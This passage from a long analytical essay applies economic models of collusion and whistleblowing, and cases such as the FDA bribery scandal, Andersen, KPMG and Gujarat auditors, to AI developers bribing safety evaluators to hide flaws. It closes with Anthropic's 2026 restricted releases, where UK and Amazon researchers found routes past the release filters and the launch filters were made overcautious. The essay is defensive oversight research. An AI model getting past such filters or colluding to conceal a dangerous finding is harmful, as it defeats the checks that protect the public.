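| Dilip Shah, head of Quad | Paid $32,000 | 60 days of work release, a suspended prison term and a $250,000 fine |
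| Raju Vegesna, head of American Therapeutics | Paid over $60,000 | Two years in prison |
| Par and its subsidiary Quad | Their executives made the payments | $400,400 in fines and charges |

Chang's fine was about an eighth of what he had taken. If it had been the only penalty, he would have come out $68,000 ahead even if he had been certain of being caught. He also lost his job and spent a year in custody outside working hours. None of the four FDA employees who pleaded guilty to taking money went to prison. Vegesna didn't start his sentence on time. The judge let him travel to India first, and he hadn't come back by the end of October 1990.

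Prosecutors could also win a conviction by proving that someone had lied. A jury convicted Marvin Seife, who had run the generic drugs division for 18 years, of perjury for denying that he had accepted meals from the industry. Pink Sheet's *Former Generic Industry Exec Who Went Undercover For DOJ No Longer Debarred* mentions a company vice-president who received 27 months in prison for false statements to the FDA about six drug applications, a longer sentence than any in the table. A favour from an AI developer is hard to prove, but if knowingly filing a false evaluation report were itself a crime, prosecutors would need to show only what the evaluator knew and wrote.

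In the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992*, the U.S. Congress found "substantial evidence that significant corruption occurred" in generic drug approvals and added a penalty called debarment. The resulting section of the U.S. Code, *Debarment, temporary denial of approval, and suspension*, requires the government to bar a company from applying for generic approvals if a court convicts it of a serious crime connected with them. The law also requires bans for individuals.

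The agency then used the law against people whose sentences had been light. One order (FDA, 1994) banned Brancato, who had accepted $4,300. Another (FDA, 1994) permanently banned Ashok Patel, a former Par executive, from working for any company with a drug application. Retraction Watch's *Former FDA chemist who admitted taking bribe wins back right to work* (2015) reports that the FDA lifted Brancato's ban after about two decades because he had helped investigators. If the ban cost him even $10,000 a year, which is a guess, he lost about $200,000, nearly fifty times what he had taken.

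Debarment therefore made the punishment much heavier without requiring a fine that nobody could pay. It is hard to tell how much bribery it prevented, because Congress applied it to the whole industry at once, leaving no comparison group. An important difference from the invented case is that the companies seem to have bought favourable treatment rather than silence about a danger. The judge said there was no evidence that Chang had let unsafe drugs onto the market.

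The way the scandal came out is only partly encouraging for AI. Mylan could see that its own applications were going badly, which gave it a grievance and a sign that something was wrong. A rival AI developer would gain from exposing a competitor's hidden flaw, and could test the competitor's model after release, but it would have no particular reason to suspect that an evaluator had already found the flaw.

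### Arthur Andersen's reputation

An evaluator with a valuable reputation has more to lose from damage to it than from any fine. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, with revenue of about $9.3 billion in 2001. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, roughly half of that for services other than the audit.

Enron's fees were less than 0.6% of Andersen's revenue. If a scandal would cost the firm only one year of revenue, keeping Enron happy for another year made sense only if the chance of a scandal was below 0.6%. Andersen's partners knew Enron was risky. In February 2001 a group of them discussed whether to keep it as a client and decided to do so. One partner wrote in notes of the meeting that the fees might reach $100 million a year.

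Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The judge fined the firm $500,000, which hardly mattered, since clients had been leaving for months and the firm had already given up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then it was too late to save the firm.

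No court found that Andersen had sold its silence, and bad judgment may have contributed to its failures as much as greed did. But the threat of losing a multibillion-dollar business didn't produce a reliable audit. One likely reason is that the decision-makers' interests differed from the firm's. The partner in charge of the Enron account owed much of his standing to that one client, while the damage from a scandal would fall on about 85,000 employees. In the formula, L should be the loss to whoever decides what the report says, which may be far smaller than the loss to the organisation.

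A firm's reputation for honesty also has to matter to those who give it work. Companies left Andersen because investors no longer trusted accounts it had audited. An AI evaluator gets its access from developers, and some of them might quietly prefer an evaluator known to be lenient. If a public funder chose the evaluators, a reputation for honesty could become more profitable than one for leniency.

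Andersen's collapse may also have made later threats less believable, because it left only four very large accounting firms. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 that it had sold unlawful tax shelters, the Justice Department accepted $456 million and deferred prosecution instead of risking another collapse. Only a few organisations can test frontier models, so a government might be just as reluctant to ban an evaluator.

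### Inspection plans and jobs at KPMG

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Its inspectors check a selection of each firm's audits, and the firm isn't supposed to know in advance which ones. KPMG had been doing poorly in these inspections, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, an official from the board, who brought confidential inspection plans with him.

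Two of Sweet's former colleagues then passed him more information. Cynthia Holder did so while she was trying to get a job at KPMG, and the firm hired her. Jeffrey Wada leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and asked for help getting a job at KPMG too. KPMG staff used the information to go back over the listed audits before the inspectors arrived.

The side payment here was a job or the hope of one, much as Laffont and Tirole expected. It was also cheap, since Wada handed over the lists without having been hired and never got the job. All of these people worked in a profession built on checking records and had seen what happened to Andersen, but this didn't deter them, presumably because they thought nobody would find out.

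The leak came to light in early 2017, when someone inside KPMG reported it. The firm dismissed several partners, including the head of its audit practice, and in January 2018 prosecutors charged six people. In 2019 a judge sentenced David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, to a year and a day in prison, Wada to nine months and Holder to eight. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty the same year for the leak and for cheating by its staff on training exams.

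The KPMG prosecutors had relied on fraud laws, arguing that the inspection plans were the board's property. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in a different case that a regulator's confidential plans generally don't count as property under those laws, which undercut the basis of the KPMG convictions. If no law clearly made it a crime to hide a finding, an evaluator would take the threat of prison less seriously.

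## Several evaluators, random assignment and uncertain pay

The leak at KPMG came to light because another person at the firm knew about it. In the hypothetical case, only one evaluator has the evidence, and the developer knows what that evaluator would earn by reporting it, so the two can agree on a price for silence. A principal can make such a deal harder to reach by giving several evaluators the same evidence, hiding the size of the reward from the developer, or choosing and paying the evaluator instead of letting the developer do so.

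### One prize for several evaluators

Suppose n evaluators hold the same evidence about the water-supply flaw, and the principal offers a single prize, R, to the first to disclose it. The finding stays hidden only if all n keep quiet. An evaluator that expects the others to keep quiet can collect the whole prize by disclosing, so the developer has to give each of them benefits worth at least R. This costs the developer kR per evaluator, or nkR in total, and it won't spend more than its stake. The deal therefore fails if

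nkR ≥ Δ,

and the smallest sufficient prize is R = Δ/(nk). This algebra extends Laffont and Tirole's condition and doesn't come from their paper.

With ten evaluators, the prize falls to $50 million. The saving depends on paying the prize only once. If all ten reported and the principal paid each of them $50 million, the total would be $500 million, as much as a single evaluator would have received.

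| Evaluators holding the evidence | Prize for the first to disclose | Total if every reporter receives that amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | $500 million |
| 2 | $250 million | $500 million |
| 5 | $100 million | $500 million |
| 10 | $50 million | $500 million |

The prize works better if it stays open as long as the model is on sale. An evaluator could then accept the developer's grant or computing time and still collect the prize later by disclosing the finding, so the developer would have to spread its favours over years to keep every evaluator quiet.

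*Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* (Felli and Hortala-Vallve, 2015) studies a principal that encourages this kind of betrayal. In the model, the supervisor knows less than the agent and may learn more while they negotiate a side deal. The principal promises to compensate the supervisor for breaking the deal and reporting it. An agent who foresees this refuses to negotiate, so the principal never has to pay. The promise also lets the supervisor blackmail an honest agent by threatening to report a deal that never existed. The principal solves this by letting the agent report the threat.

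An AI evaluator usually knows about the flaw before negotiation starts, so it has less to learn from the developer. But the developer's offer would be evidence, and a principal could reward the evaluator for recording it.

### Two evaluators in a prisoner's dilemma

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, worked out a related scheme in which two supervisors check each other. It addresses the problem that every supervisor is corruptible, so a second one sent to watch the first seems to need a third, and so on.

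Both supervisors in the model learn the truth about the agent and hold proof of it. The agent can offer each a bribe, and the supervisors report at the same time. If their reports agree, the principal pays no reward. If one reports the truth and the other lies, the principal rewards the truth-teller and punishes the liar.

In the invented case, with a transfer cost of 2, the developer can offer each of two evaluators at most $250 million in benefits. Suppose the reward is $260 million and the punishment is as bad as losing $300 million. An evaluator that stays silent keeps its benefits even if the other one reports.

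| | Second evaluator reports | Second evaluator stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator reports | Both get nothing | First gains $260 million, second loses $50 million |
| First evaluator stays silent | First loses $50 million, second gains $260 million | Both gain $250 million |

Each evaluator does better by reporting, whatever the other does. If the other stays silent, reporting brings $260 million instead of $250 million. If the other reports, reporting avoids a loss of $50 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be richer if they stayed silent, but neither can rely on the other to do so.

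The scheme needs a reward larger than the bribe and a punishment at least as large as it. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, bribes lose no value in transfer, so the agent can offer each of the two supervisors up to half of what it has to lose, and the reward has to exceed that half. This matches Δ/(nk) when n is 2 and k is 1. Their scheme is cheaper than the open prize, though, because both supervisors report and the principal has to be able to pay the reward but doesn't pay it.

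The punishment is harder to arrange for AI evaluators, which can't pay $250 million. Kofman and Lawarrée suggest non-monetary punishments, from loss of face to prison. A heavy punishment might be unnecessary if the developer promises evaluators jobs for next year and withdraws the promise once the finding comes out. An evaluator that kept quiet while the other reported would then get nothing, so even a small penalty would make silence the worse choice.

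Kofman and Lawarrée thought the cost of a second supervisor was the main reason such schemes are rare, so they examined whether the principal could send the second one only some of the time. The principal can't rule out collusion, however harsh the punishment, if supervisors always know whether they are first or second, or if they never know. When each supervisor expects the other to accept bribes, neither expects to be punished, so the size of the punishment makes no difference.

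The principal can fix this by sometimes telling the second supervisor that it is second. That supervisor then knows the first one has lied and is guaranteed a reward for exposing the lie. But the sums become much larger. Suppose the agent has $1 billion to lose, no value is lost in transfer, and the principal sends a second supervisor after half of all clean reports and informs it half the time. By Kofman and Lawarrée's formulas, the reward must exceed $800 million, and at about that reward, the punishment must be worse than losing $2.2 billion. If the principal always sends both supervisors, a little over $500 million is enough for each.

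Saving money this way would make little sense for frontier AI. Even if a second evaluation cost several times the $400,000 in computing credits that METR's Hugging Face investigation used, that would be very little compared with the rewards and punishments needed to do without it.

### Evaluators that miss things

In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, supervisors never miss the truth, but the evaluator in the invented case misses half of all serious flaws. If two honest evaluators search independently, there is a 50% chance that only one of them will find a given serious flaw. Punishing the one that reported nothing would then be unjust, and the principal would owe the other the reward.

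Missed flaws also weaken the open prize, because the developer has to pay only the evaluators that found something. If ten evaluators test the model and three find the flaw, the relevant n is 3. The principal must set the prize before knowing that number. The table assumes each of the ten has an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw.

| Prize | Evaluators that must find the flaw for the prize to be large enough | Chance that at least that many find it |
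|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10 | 0.1% |
| $100 million | 5 | 62% |
| $125 million | 4 | 83% |
| $250 million | 2 | 99% |
| $500 million | 1 | 99.9% |

The $50 million prize is therefore almost useless unless all the evaluators are sure to find the flaw. But a $100 million prize would expose 62% of serious flaws, compared with 50% for one evaluator with a $500 million reward. If one model in ten has a serious flaw, the prize would cost an average of about $6 million per model, and the single evaluator's reward about $25 million. Even if each evaluator charged $1 million for its tests, the total would be about $16 million for ten evaluators and $26 million for one.

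Real evaluators probably share many blind spots, because they read the same research and use similar methods. This overlap means that a smaller prize is enough, but also that more flaws go undetected. If all ten evaluators always found the same flaws, $50 million would be enough because all ten would hold the evidence for every finding, but they would miss half of all serious flaws, just as a single evaluator does. A principal that wants more flaws found should choose evaluators with different methods, but it will need a larger prize because fewer of them will hold each piece of evidence.

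### Evaluators that act together

The prize falls with the number of evaluators only if they decide separately. If all ten bargain as a group and can trust each other, they would share one prize for disclosing but up to $500 million in benefits for staying silent, so the prize would have to be $500 million again. If they form two groups of five, it would have to be $250 million. The n in the formula is therefore the number of groups that can't coordinate with each other, which may be much smaller than the number of organisations.

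Kofman and Lawarrée warn that repeated dealings make collusion more likely and that the principal must keep the supervisors from communicating. They consider this reasonable for a government or large corporation with many supervisors to choose from. But AI evaluation is a small field in which the same few organisations test model after model, and they have good reasons to talk, since sharing methods improves everyone's tests.

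Kofman and Lawarrée note that Tirole's original model rules out a second supervisor. A close-knit group of evaluators is closer to this single-supervisor case than its number of offices suggests.

Each extra evaluator also adds a risk of leaks. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the unreleased model or the method of attack, the chance of at least one leak among ten evaluators is almost 10%. Anthropic, which already redacted evidence from METR's report, would presumably be more reluctant to share such material with ten organisations. A leak of the water-supply method could also cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. Two or three evaluators from different backgrounds, such as a government institute and a nonprofit with separate funding, may therefore be better than ten.

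### Employees who know about the flaw

The developer's own staff can also hold the evidence, because someone has to read the evaluator's message, judge how serious the flaw is, and decide to keep the release date. If employees can claim the prize too, the developer has to buy their silence as well as the evaluator's.

For employees, the transfer cost is close to 1. R then equals Δ divided by the sum of everyone's transfer costs. With one evaluator at a transfer cost of 2 and 20 informed employees at 1 each, the sum is 22 and the prize is about $45 million. If the developer confines the secret to three employees, the sum is 5 and the prize is $200 million.

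An employee who discloses may also lose a job, shares and friends. Suppose each of the 20 employees values this loss at $10 million. The developer can then keep each of them quiet for $10 million less than the prize, so the prize has to rise to about $55 million. If the loss is $40 million each, which is possible for early employees with many shares, the prize has to be about $82 million. Both prizes are still much less than $500 million, but employees who work together every day may also act as a group.

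Retaliation costs the developer less than bribery. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a principal that relies on reports from an informed monitor when the agent can credibly threaten to punish likely whistleblowers. If the principal intervenes only after a report, the agent can infer from any intervention that somebody talked. Ortner and Chassang describe the remedy as limiting how much the principal's response reveals. An AI regulator could do this by opening some investigations without a report and by paying prizes confidentially.

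### Rewards the developer can't see

A developer that doesn't know the evaluator's reward doesn't know how large a bribe to offer. In Ortner and Chassang's model, the principal draws the monitor's wage at random and tells only the monitor. The criminal must then choose between a high bribe, which overpays many monitors, and a low one, which some monitors will refuse.

The simplest version, adapted here to AI, uses two wages. Suppose the developer could save $400 million by skipping safety work, which would leave a flaw in the model, and would lose $1 billion if an evaluator reported the flaw. At a transfer cost of 2, a known reward of $200 million is enough to remove the temptation, because outbidding it would cost the developer the full $400 million it would save.

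Now suppose the principal secretly promises $200 million to 40% of evaluators and nothing to the rest.

| What the developer does | Average result for the developer |
|---|---|
| Does the safety work | No gain |
| Skips it and offers the evaluator a token benefit | Saves $400 million, but has a 40% chance of losing $1 billion, so no gain |
| Skips it and offers benefits worth $200 million | Saves $400 million and spends $400 million, so no gain |

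The developer gains nothing by skipping the work, and the principal could make skipping it a loss by slightly raising both the reward and the share of evaluators who are promised it. The average promised reward is $80 million instead of $200 million. This 60% saving matches Ortner and Chassang's formula for two wages, in which the share saved is 1 minus the ratio of the gain from the crime to the cost of prosecution.

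However, this scheme works by deterring developers from cutting corners, and many AI flaws arise by accident. If a flaw is accidental, the developer can offer every evaluator a token benefit and succeed 60% of the time. To guarantee a report without any other penalty, the principal would have to promise every evaluator the full $500 million, because the developer would gain by bribing anyone promised less.

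Punishing attempted bribes could close this gap. Suppose 40% of evaluators have a promised reward of $500 million, the rest have none, and an evaluator that refuses an offer can prove the developer made it. A token offer then gives the developer a 60% chance of keeping $1 billion and a 40% chance of being fined. If the fine is $1.5 billion, the developer's average gain is zero. A $500 million offer would succeed but cost the whole $1 billion. The average promised reward would be $200 million, and accidental flaws would also be revealed.

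Ortner and Chassang give an example of such hard-to-bribe monitors. In New York City's Operation Ampscam, police officers posed as inspectors of electrical installations and arrested contractors who tried to pay them to approve poor work. A job offer to an evaluator's lead tester would be much harder to prosecute than a payment like that.

The principal must also commit to the announced mixture of rewards, since it would be tempted to give everyone the low one. Ortner and Chassang suggest fixing the total budget first, so that the principal has nothing to gain by changing the mixture. Evaluators must be unable to prove what they have been promised. Otherwise, an evaluator with a large reward would want to show the developer its contract to get a larger bribe, and the developer would infer that any evaluator that showed nothing could be bribed for less.

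Ortner and Chassang suggest varying the amount of scrutiny instead of pay. An evaluator would find it harder to prove to the developer how much scrutiny it faces than how much it earns. Varying scrutiny is also fairer, because close scrutiny burdens an honest evaluator very little. For AI, the principal could secretly tell some evaluators that a second team will repeat all their tests.

Randomizing evaluators' pay and hiding it from the developer can also backfire. Evaluators already differ in how much they would hate to lie, and the developer can't see this either. Ortner and Chassang show that, depending on how this aversion is distributed, random rewards can make bribery more profitable on average than a fixed reward with the same budget. They propose testing small changes and keeping those that produce more reports of crime, all else equal. That would work for a large inspectorate, but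 serious findings about frontier models are too rare to show whether a small change helped.

### Getting the truth for nothing

A more ambitious scheme makes the developer's own payments random as well. In *Sweet Lemons* (2020), von Negenborn and Pollrich prove that a principal can then obtain the supervisor's information despite collusion, while paying the supervisor nothing on average. Bribery fails for the same reason that used-car sales can fail, where buyers refuse to trade because they can't tell good cars from bad ones.

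An earlier version of *Sweet Lemons* (Pollrich and von Negenborn, 2018) gives an example with three secret contracts. The table adapts it to a $1 billion stake and a transfer cost of 1. The principal picks one contract at random and tells only the evaluator which it is. The developer and the evaluator must each report on the model, and the principal penalizes both heavily if their reports disagree.

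| Secret contract | If both report the flaw | If both report nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A | Developer receives $2.2 billion, evaluator pays $1.1 billion | The same |
| B | Developer pays $2.2 billion, evaluator receives $1.1 billion | No payments |
| C | No payments | Developer pays $2.2 billion, evaluator receives $1.1 billion |

If both report the flaw, each receives nothing on average. Suppose the developer offers the evaluator $500 million to report no flaw. The evaluator accepts under contract A, where its official pay is the same either way, and under contract C, where the false report earns it another $1.1 billion. It refuses under contract B, where the false report would cost it $1.1 billion.

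The developer therefore gets its way under A and C. Under A it gains $2.7 billion, including the $1 billion stake. Under B it pays $2.2 billion, and under C it loses $1.7 billion, so it loses $400 million on average. A bribe above $1.1 billion would persuade every evaluator but cost more than the stake, so the developer does best to offer nothing.

This scheme is demanding for both the principal and the evaluator. Under contract A, an organisation of thirty people would have to pay $1.1 billion. The 2018 paper suggests that, if the principal can't take money from the supervisor, it can offer incentive payments under contracts that it draws very rarely, which brings the average cost close to zero. But the principal would still need to credibly promise enormous payments.

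The principal would also need the power to charge or pay the developer billions of dollars at random. And von Negenborn and Pollrich acknowledge that the scheme works only if the bribe can't depend on the official payments. Once the developer received its bill, it could often tell which contract had applied, so it could agree in advance to pay the evaluator a bribe that depended on the contract. Preventing collusion doesn't have to be expensive in theory, but a principal for frontier AI could hardly use this scheme.

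### Random assignment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested random assignment and central payment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator.

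The old system already had safeguards. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors that filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, so they could shop for a lenient one. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees ($800). Some auditors apparently didn't take all the measurements they reported.

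The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900) per plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
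- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure honesty under the old rules, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the other plants. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors there reported 7% of readings as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of readings as just under the limit, compared with 19% for the colleges. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

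The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so Duflo and colleagues attribute the change to incentives rather than to who the auditors were.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator usually kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

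These results are surprising if honest reporting always requires a reward as large as the bribe the inspected firm could offer. The best auditors earned only $350 more per audit than the worst, while a plant could lose its power supply. The other rules may have made bribes harder to arrange and false reports easier to detect, or plants may not yet have learned to bribe auditors they hadn't chosen. Ortner and Chassang suggest that an inspection system may work well at first and fail later, as firms discover that bribes work. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

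### What could work with few evaluators and few developers

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues expect them to depend on each other. Without checks, auditors could pass their higher pay back to the plant as a side payment. Even with checks, they would still have a reason to be known as lenient if they weren't randomly assigned. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, though this evidence doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

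Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, through a common fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose. It works no matter how few evaluators there are.

Repeat checks may suit AI even better than factories, because pollution varies from day to day, while a developer can preserve the exact version of a model for a second team. But Gujarat's rate of 20% would be too low for the largest stakes. If the second team also finds half of all serious flaws, a hidden flaw has only a 10% chance of being found, which only lowers the required reward from $500 million to $450 million. Retesting every model would lower it to $250 million, if the second team is honest and finds the flaw before the developer profits from the release.

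The second team would also need to be hard to bribe. In the Gujarat experiment, it came from colleges that were never allowed to audit the participating plants. A government institute could similarly check a nonprofit's work, but both may want early access to the same developer's next model.

Random assignment would be much less effective with so few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of plants. If four evaluators shared the testing of a developer that released eight models a year, each would test about two of its models a year. The developer could give all four computing time or jobs and expect to benefit later.

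Evaluators also aren't interchangeable. A team that is good at testing for biological weapons may know little about hacking, so a draw for one kind of test might have only one or two candidates. Learning to use a developer's systems also takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when the auditor has to learn a complicated business, but a longer assignment gives auditor and client more time to become friendly. For AI, the principal could announce the evaluator shortly before testing begins if several teams had already passed the developer's security checks.

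The accuracy bonus would be hard to copy in AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors measured quantities such as milligrams of dust, so the researchers could calculate the auditors' errors and rank dozens of firms. An AI evaluator has to judge whether a model gives serious help to an amateur attacker, and a second team might honestly disagree. A bonus for matching the second team could encourage both to report whatever they expect the other to say.

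None of these rules would directly change the incentives of the developer's own testers, who run most of the published tests. A principal can send outsiders to repeat those tests, but it can't randomly assign the developer's testers to a different employer.

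## Making less depend on a single report

The developer in the invented case offers so much for silence because the report decides whether it loses $1 billion. A principal can shrink the offer by attaching milder consequences to a bad report or smaller benefits to a clean one. The first result Laffont and Tirole list is that an organisation that fears collusion reduces what interested parties stand to gain from its decisions. The Congress in their model can raise money fairly cheaply, so it needs only a small reduction, but a principal with $10 million to spend would need a drastic one.

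### Asking the firm for less

In the $80 million project, managers with good technology gain $7.5 million if the agency stays silent. Congress can reduce that gain by asking for less cost-cutting. Suppose the burden of effort rises with the square of the cut, which fits the earlier figures. With a target of $84 million, managers with poor technology have to cut $16 million and need to be paid $6.4 million for the effort. Managers with good technology have to cut only $6 million, which they would do for $0.9 million. If the agency stays silent, they are paid the same $6.4 million, so they gain $5.5 million.

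| Target cost when the agency reports nothing | Managers' pay | Gain with good technology | Reward the agency needs (k = 2) | Waste if the technology is poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $10 million | $7.5 million | $3.75 million | None |
| $84 million | $6.4 million | $5.5 million | $2.75 million | $0.4 million |
| $90 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $2.5 million |
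| $100 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $10 million |

The waste is the amount by which the target and the managers' pay together exceed $90 million, the lowest possible total. In the last row, Congress reimburses the firm's costs, and the agency has nothing to sell to the firm.

Laffont and Tirole prove in their Proposition 1 that Congress should move some way down this table when the firm can bribe the agency. Doing so weakens the firm's incentive to save money, which leaves the firm a smaller gain to protect. How far Congress should move depends on the cost of public money. Suppose good and poor technology are equally likely, the agency finds proof half the time, and each dollar of taxes does 30 cents of damage. Their formula then gives a best target of about $82.3 million if bribes are impossible and $83.5 million if k is 2, so the threat of bribery changes the project very little.

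A hard limit on the agency's reward changes it much more. If Congress could pay no more than $1.25 million for a damaging report, the target would have to rise to $90 million, and the waste would be $2.5 million instead of about $0.3 million.

Congress can also let the firm keep part of its gain after a damaging report. Laffont and Tirole mention this as an option when the agency is very averse to risk and the firm is less averse. It costs Congress something each time the agency finds proof, but it lowers the reward needed to keep the agency from colluding, because the firm has less to lose from the report.

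### Rules that ignore the report

Laffont and Tirole measure an agency's discretion by how strongly Congress's decisions respond to the agency's reports. In Tirole's account, the rigid rules of large organisations are partly a defence against collusion, and such rules work by making decisions depend less on reports. For example, a company that promotes people by seniority ignores what its managers know about their staff, but the managers then have no favourable reports to trade.

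Two cases in the 1988 paper show when such a rule is worthwhile. In one, a firm serves two groups of customers and knows which group is cheaper to serve, and the more expensive group can pay it to lie. If the difference in cost is small, Congress does best to set the same price for everyone, so nobody gains from the lie. If the difference is large, ignoring it would be too wasteful, so Congress returns to setting different prices.

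In the other, harsher case, Congress lets the firm operate only at the cost that good technology makes possible, so a firm with poor technology has to close. The agency's report then changes nothing. Laffont and Tirole find that this policy becomes more attractive as bribes become easier to pay.

A principal for frontier AI could similarly let every model launch regardless of what the evaluator reports, or keep every model with strong hacking skills away from the general public.

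Many rules that sound strict do nothing to limit the evaluator's discretion. Suppose the law delays any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous abilities. Officials can no longer give in to the developer's lobbying, which is useful, but the whole $1 billion still depends on the evaluator's score. An evaluator whose honest result is 52 could save the developer that money by lowering the score two points, and a change that small might be impossible to prove.

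A sliding scale makes small distortions less valuable. If the delay rose evenly from zero days at a score of 40 to 111 days at 60, changing the score by two points would be worth about $100 million. Moving it from 60 to 40 would still be worth $1 billion.

### What a $10 million budget allows

If the principal can pay at most B for a finding, the condition R ≥ Δ/k limits the stake to

Δ ≤ kB.

With B at $10 million and k at 2, the report can affect at most $20 million. At the earlier estimate of $9 million a day, a delay of about two days would cost that much. The flaw in the invented case takes 111 days to fix, so the principal would have to give up about 98% of its response.

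A government that can raise taxes has a much easier choice. Each day of delay costs the developer $9 million and adds $4.5 million to the reward. Raising that $4.5 million through taxes does about $1.35 million of economic damage, at 30 cents per dollar raised. A government that already counts the developer's loss should therefore treat delay as 15% more expensive than it would if collusion were impossible. That might justify shortening a 111-day delay by a week or two, if the last days of the repair add little safety, but it doesn't justify cutting the delay to two days.

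### Milder responses to a finding

The principal has several options between a full launch and a full stop. The table applies some of them to the invented case, at $9 million a day. It assumes that selected customers would supply 40% of the new model's profit, and that a filter blocking dangerous requests would cost the developer 5% of it.

| What follows a bad finding | Developer's stake | Reward needed (k = 2) | Developer's loss after a clean report |
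|---|---|---|---|
| No sales for 111 days | $1 billion | $500 million | Nothing |
| Sales to selected customers only, for 111 days | $600 million | $300 million | Nothing |
| The same, but every new model spends its first 60 days with selected customers | $275 million | $138 million | $324 million |
| Launch on time with a filter, for 111 days | $50 million | $25 million | Nothing |
| No sales for 11 days, because testers found the flaw 100 days before launch | $99 million | $50 million | Nothing |

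Selling to selected customers during the repair lowers the total stake because the developer keeps some of its income. This approach is safe only if the principal can tell which customers to trust.

Staging every release lowers the stake further, but mostly by making clean reports less valuable. In the example, it reduces the average cost of rewards by about $8 million per evaluation, since only one evaluation in twenty produces a serious finding. But the developer loses $324 million on almost every launch, and customers who have to wait lose something too. Preventing collusion would be a poor reason to stage every release if the principal could afford the rewards. A better reason is that problems may emerge while only a few people have the model.

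Launching with a filter lowers the stake the most, as long as the filter works and is ready. If the developer needs three weeks to build one, the delay costs it another $189 million. Building filters before the test therefore reduces a developer's temptation to hide the result.

Early checks lower the stake because the developer can repair the flaw while it finishes the rest of the model. A flaw found 100 days before launch delays the release by 11 days instead of 111. If the developer also launches with a filter during those 11 days, it loses only about $5 million, and a reward of $2.5 million is enough. This is the only combination here that fits a $10 million budget. But early checks depend on the early version resembling the final one, and some dangerous abilities may appear only in the last stages of training.

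Adding more checks is less useful than holding them earlier. Suppose ten checks, all just before launch, could each delay the release by 11 days. About $100 million would be at stake in each, but a developer that silenced the same evaluator ten times would still save $1 billion, and the ten rewards would still total $500 million. Splitting the stake helps if a different evaluator carries out each check, because a deal with the first evaluator then avoids only 11 days of delay, and the developer has to bargain again with someone new.

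Lower stakes might also make developers more willing to let outsiders test their models. A company has less reason to refuse a test that could cost it a few days of sales than one that could cost it four months.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic chose several of these intermediate options for its most capable models in 2026. This shows that such options are commercially possible, though nothing suggests that worries about collusion influenced the choice.

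Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first step. In April, the company judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so they could repair their systems. It had no plans to release the model to everyone, and intended to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

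Anthropic still expected some income, since it planned to charge participants 2.5 times the price it later set for the public version, after an initial period of free credits. Once it had decided to restrict access, another alarming report about the model's hacking skills would probably have cost it very little, because the public wasn't going to get the model anyway.

The public version, Claude Fable 5, followed on 9 June. Anthropic added filters that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older, weaker model. To launch quickly, it made the filters overcautious, and they affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Selected users received the same underlying model without some of the filters, under the name Mythos 5. In a brief early test, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a general method of getting past the filters. Anthropic disclosed this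 and launched the model. If it could only have released the model in full or not at all, disclosing the same result might have cost it much more.

Anthropic was still using this arrangement in September, when it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals. With several levels, a company can respond to a finding by moving one ability to a more restricted level while still selling the rest of the model.

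Three days after Fable's launch, researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was one of the original partners, reported a way past the filters. An Anthropic source told Axios that government officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An order restricting foreigners' access followed that evening, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, and Fable came back on 1 July.

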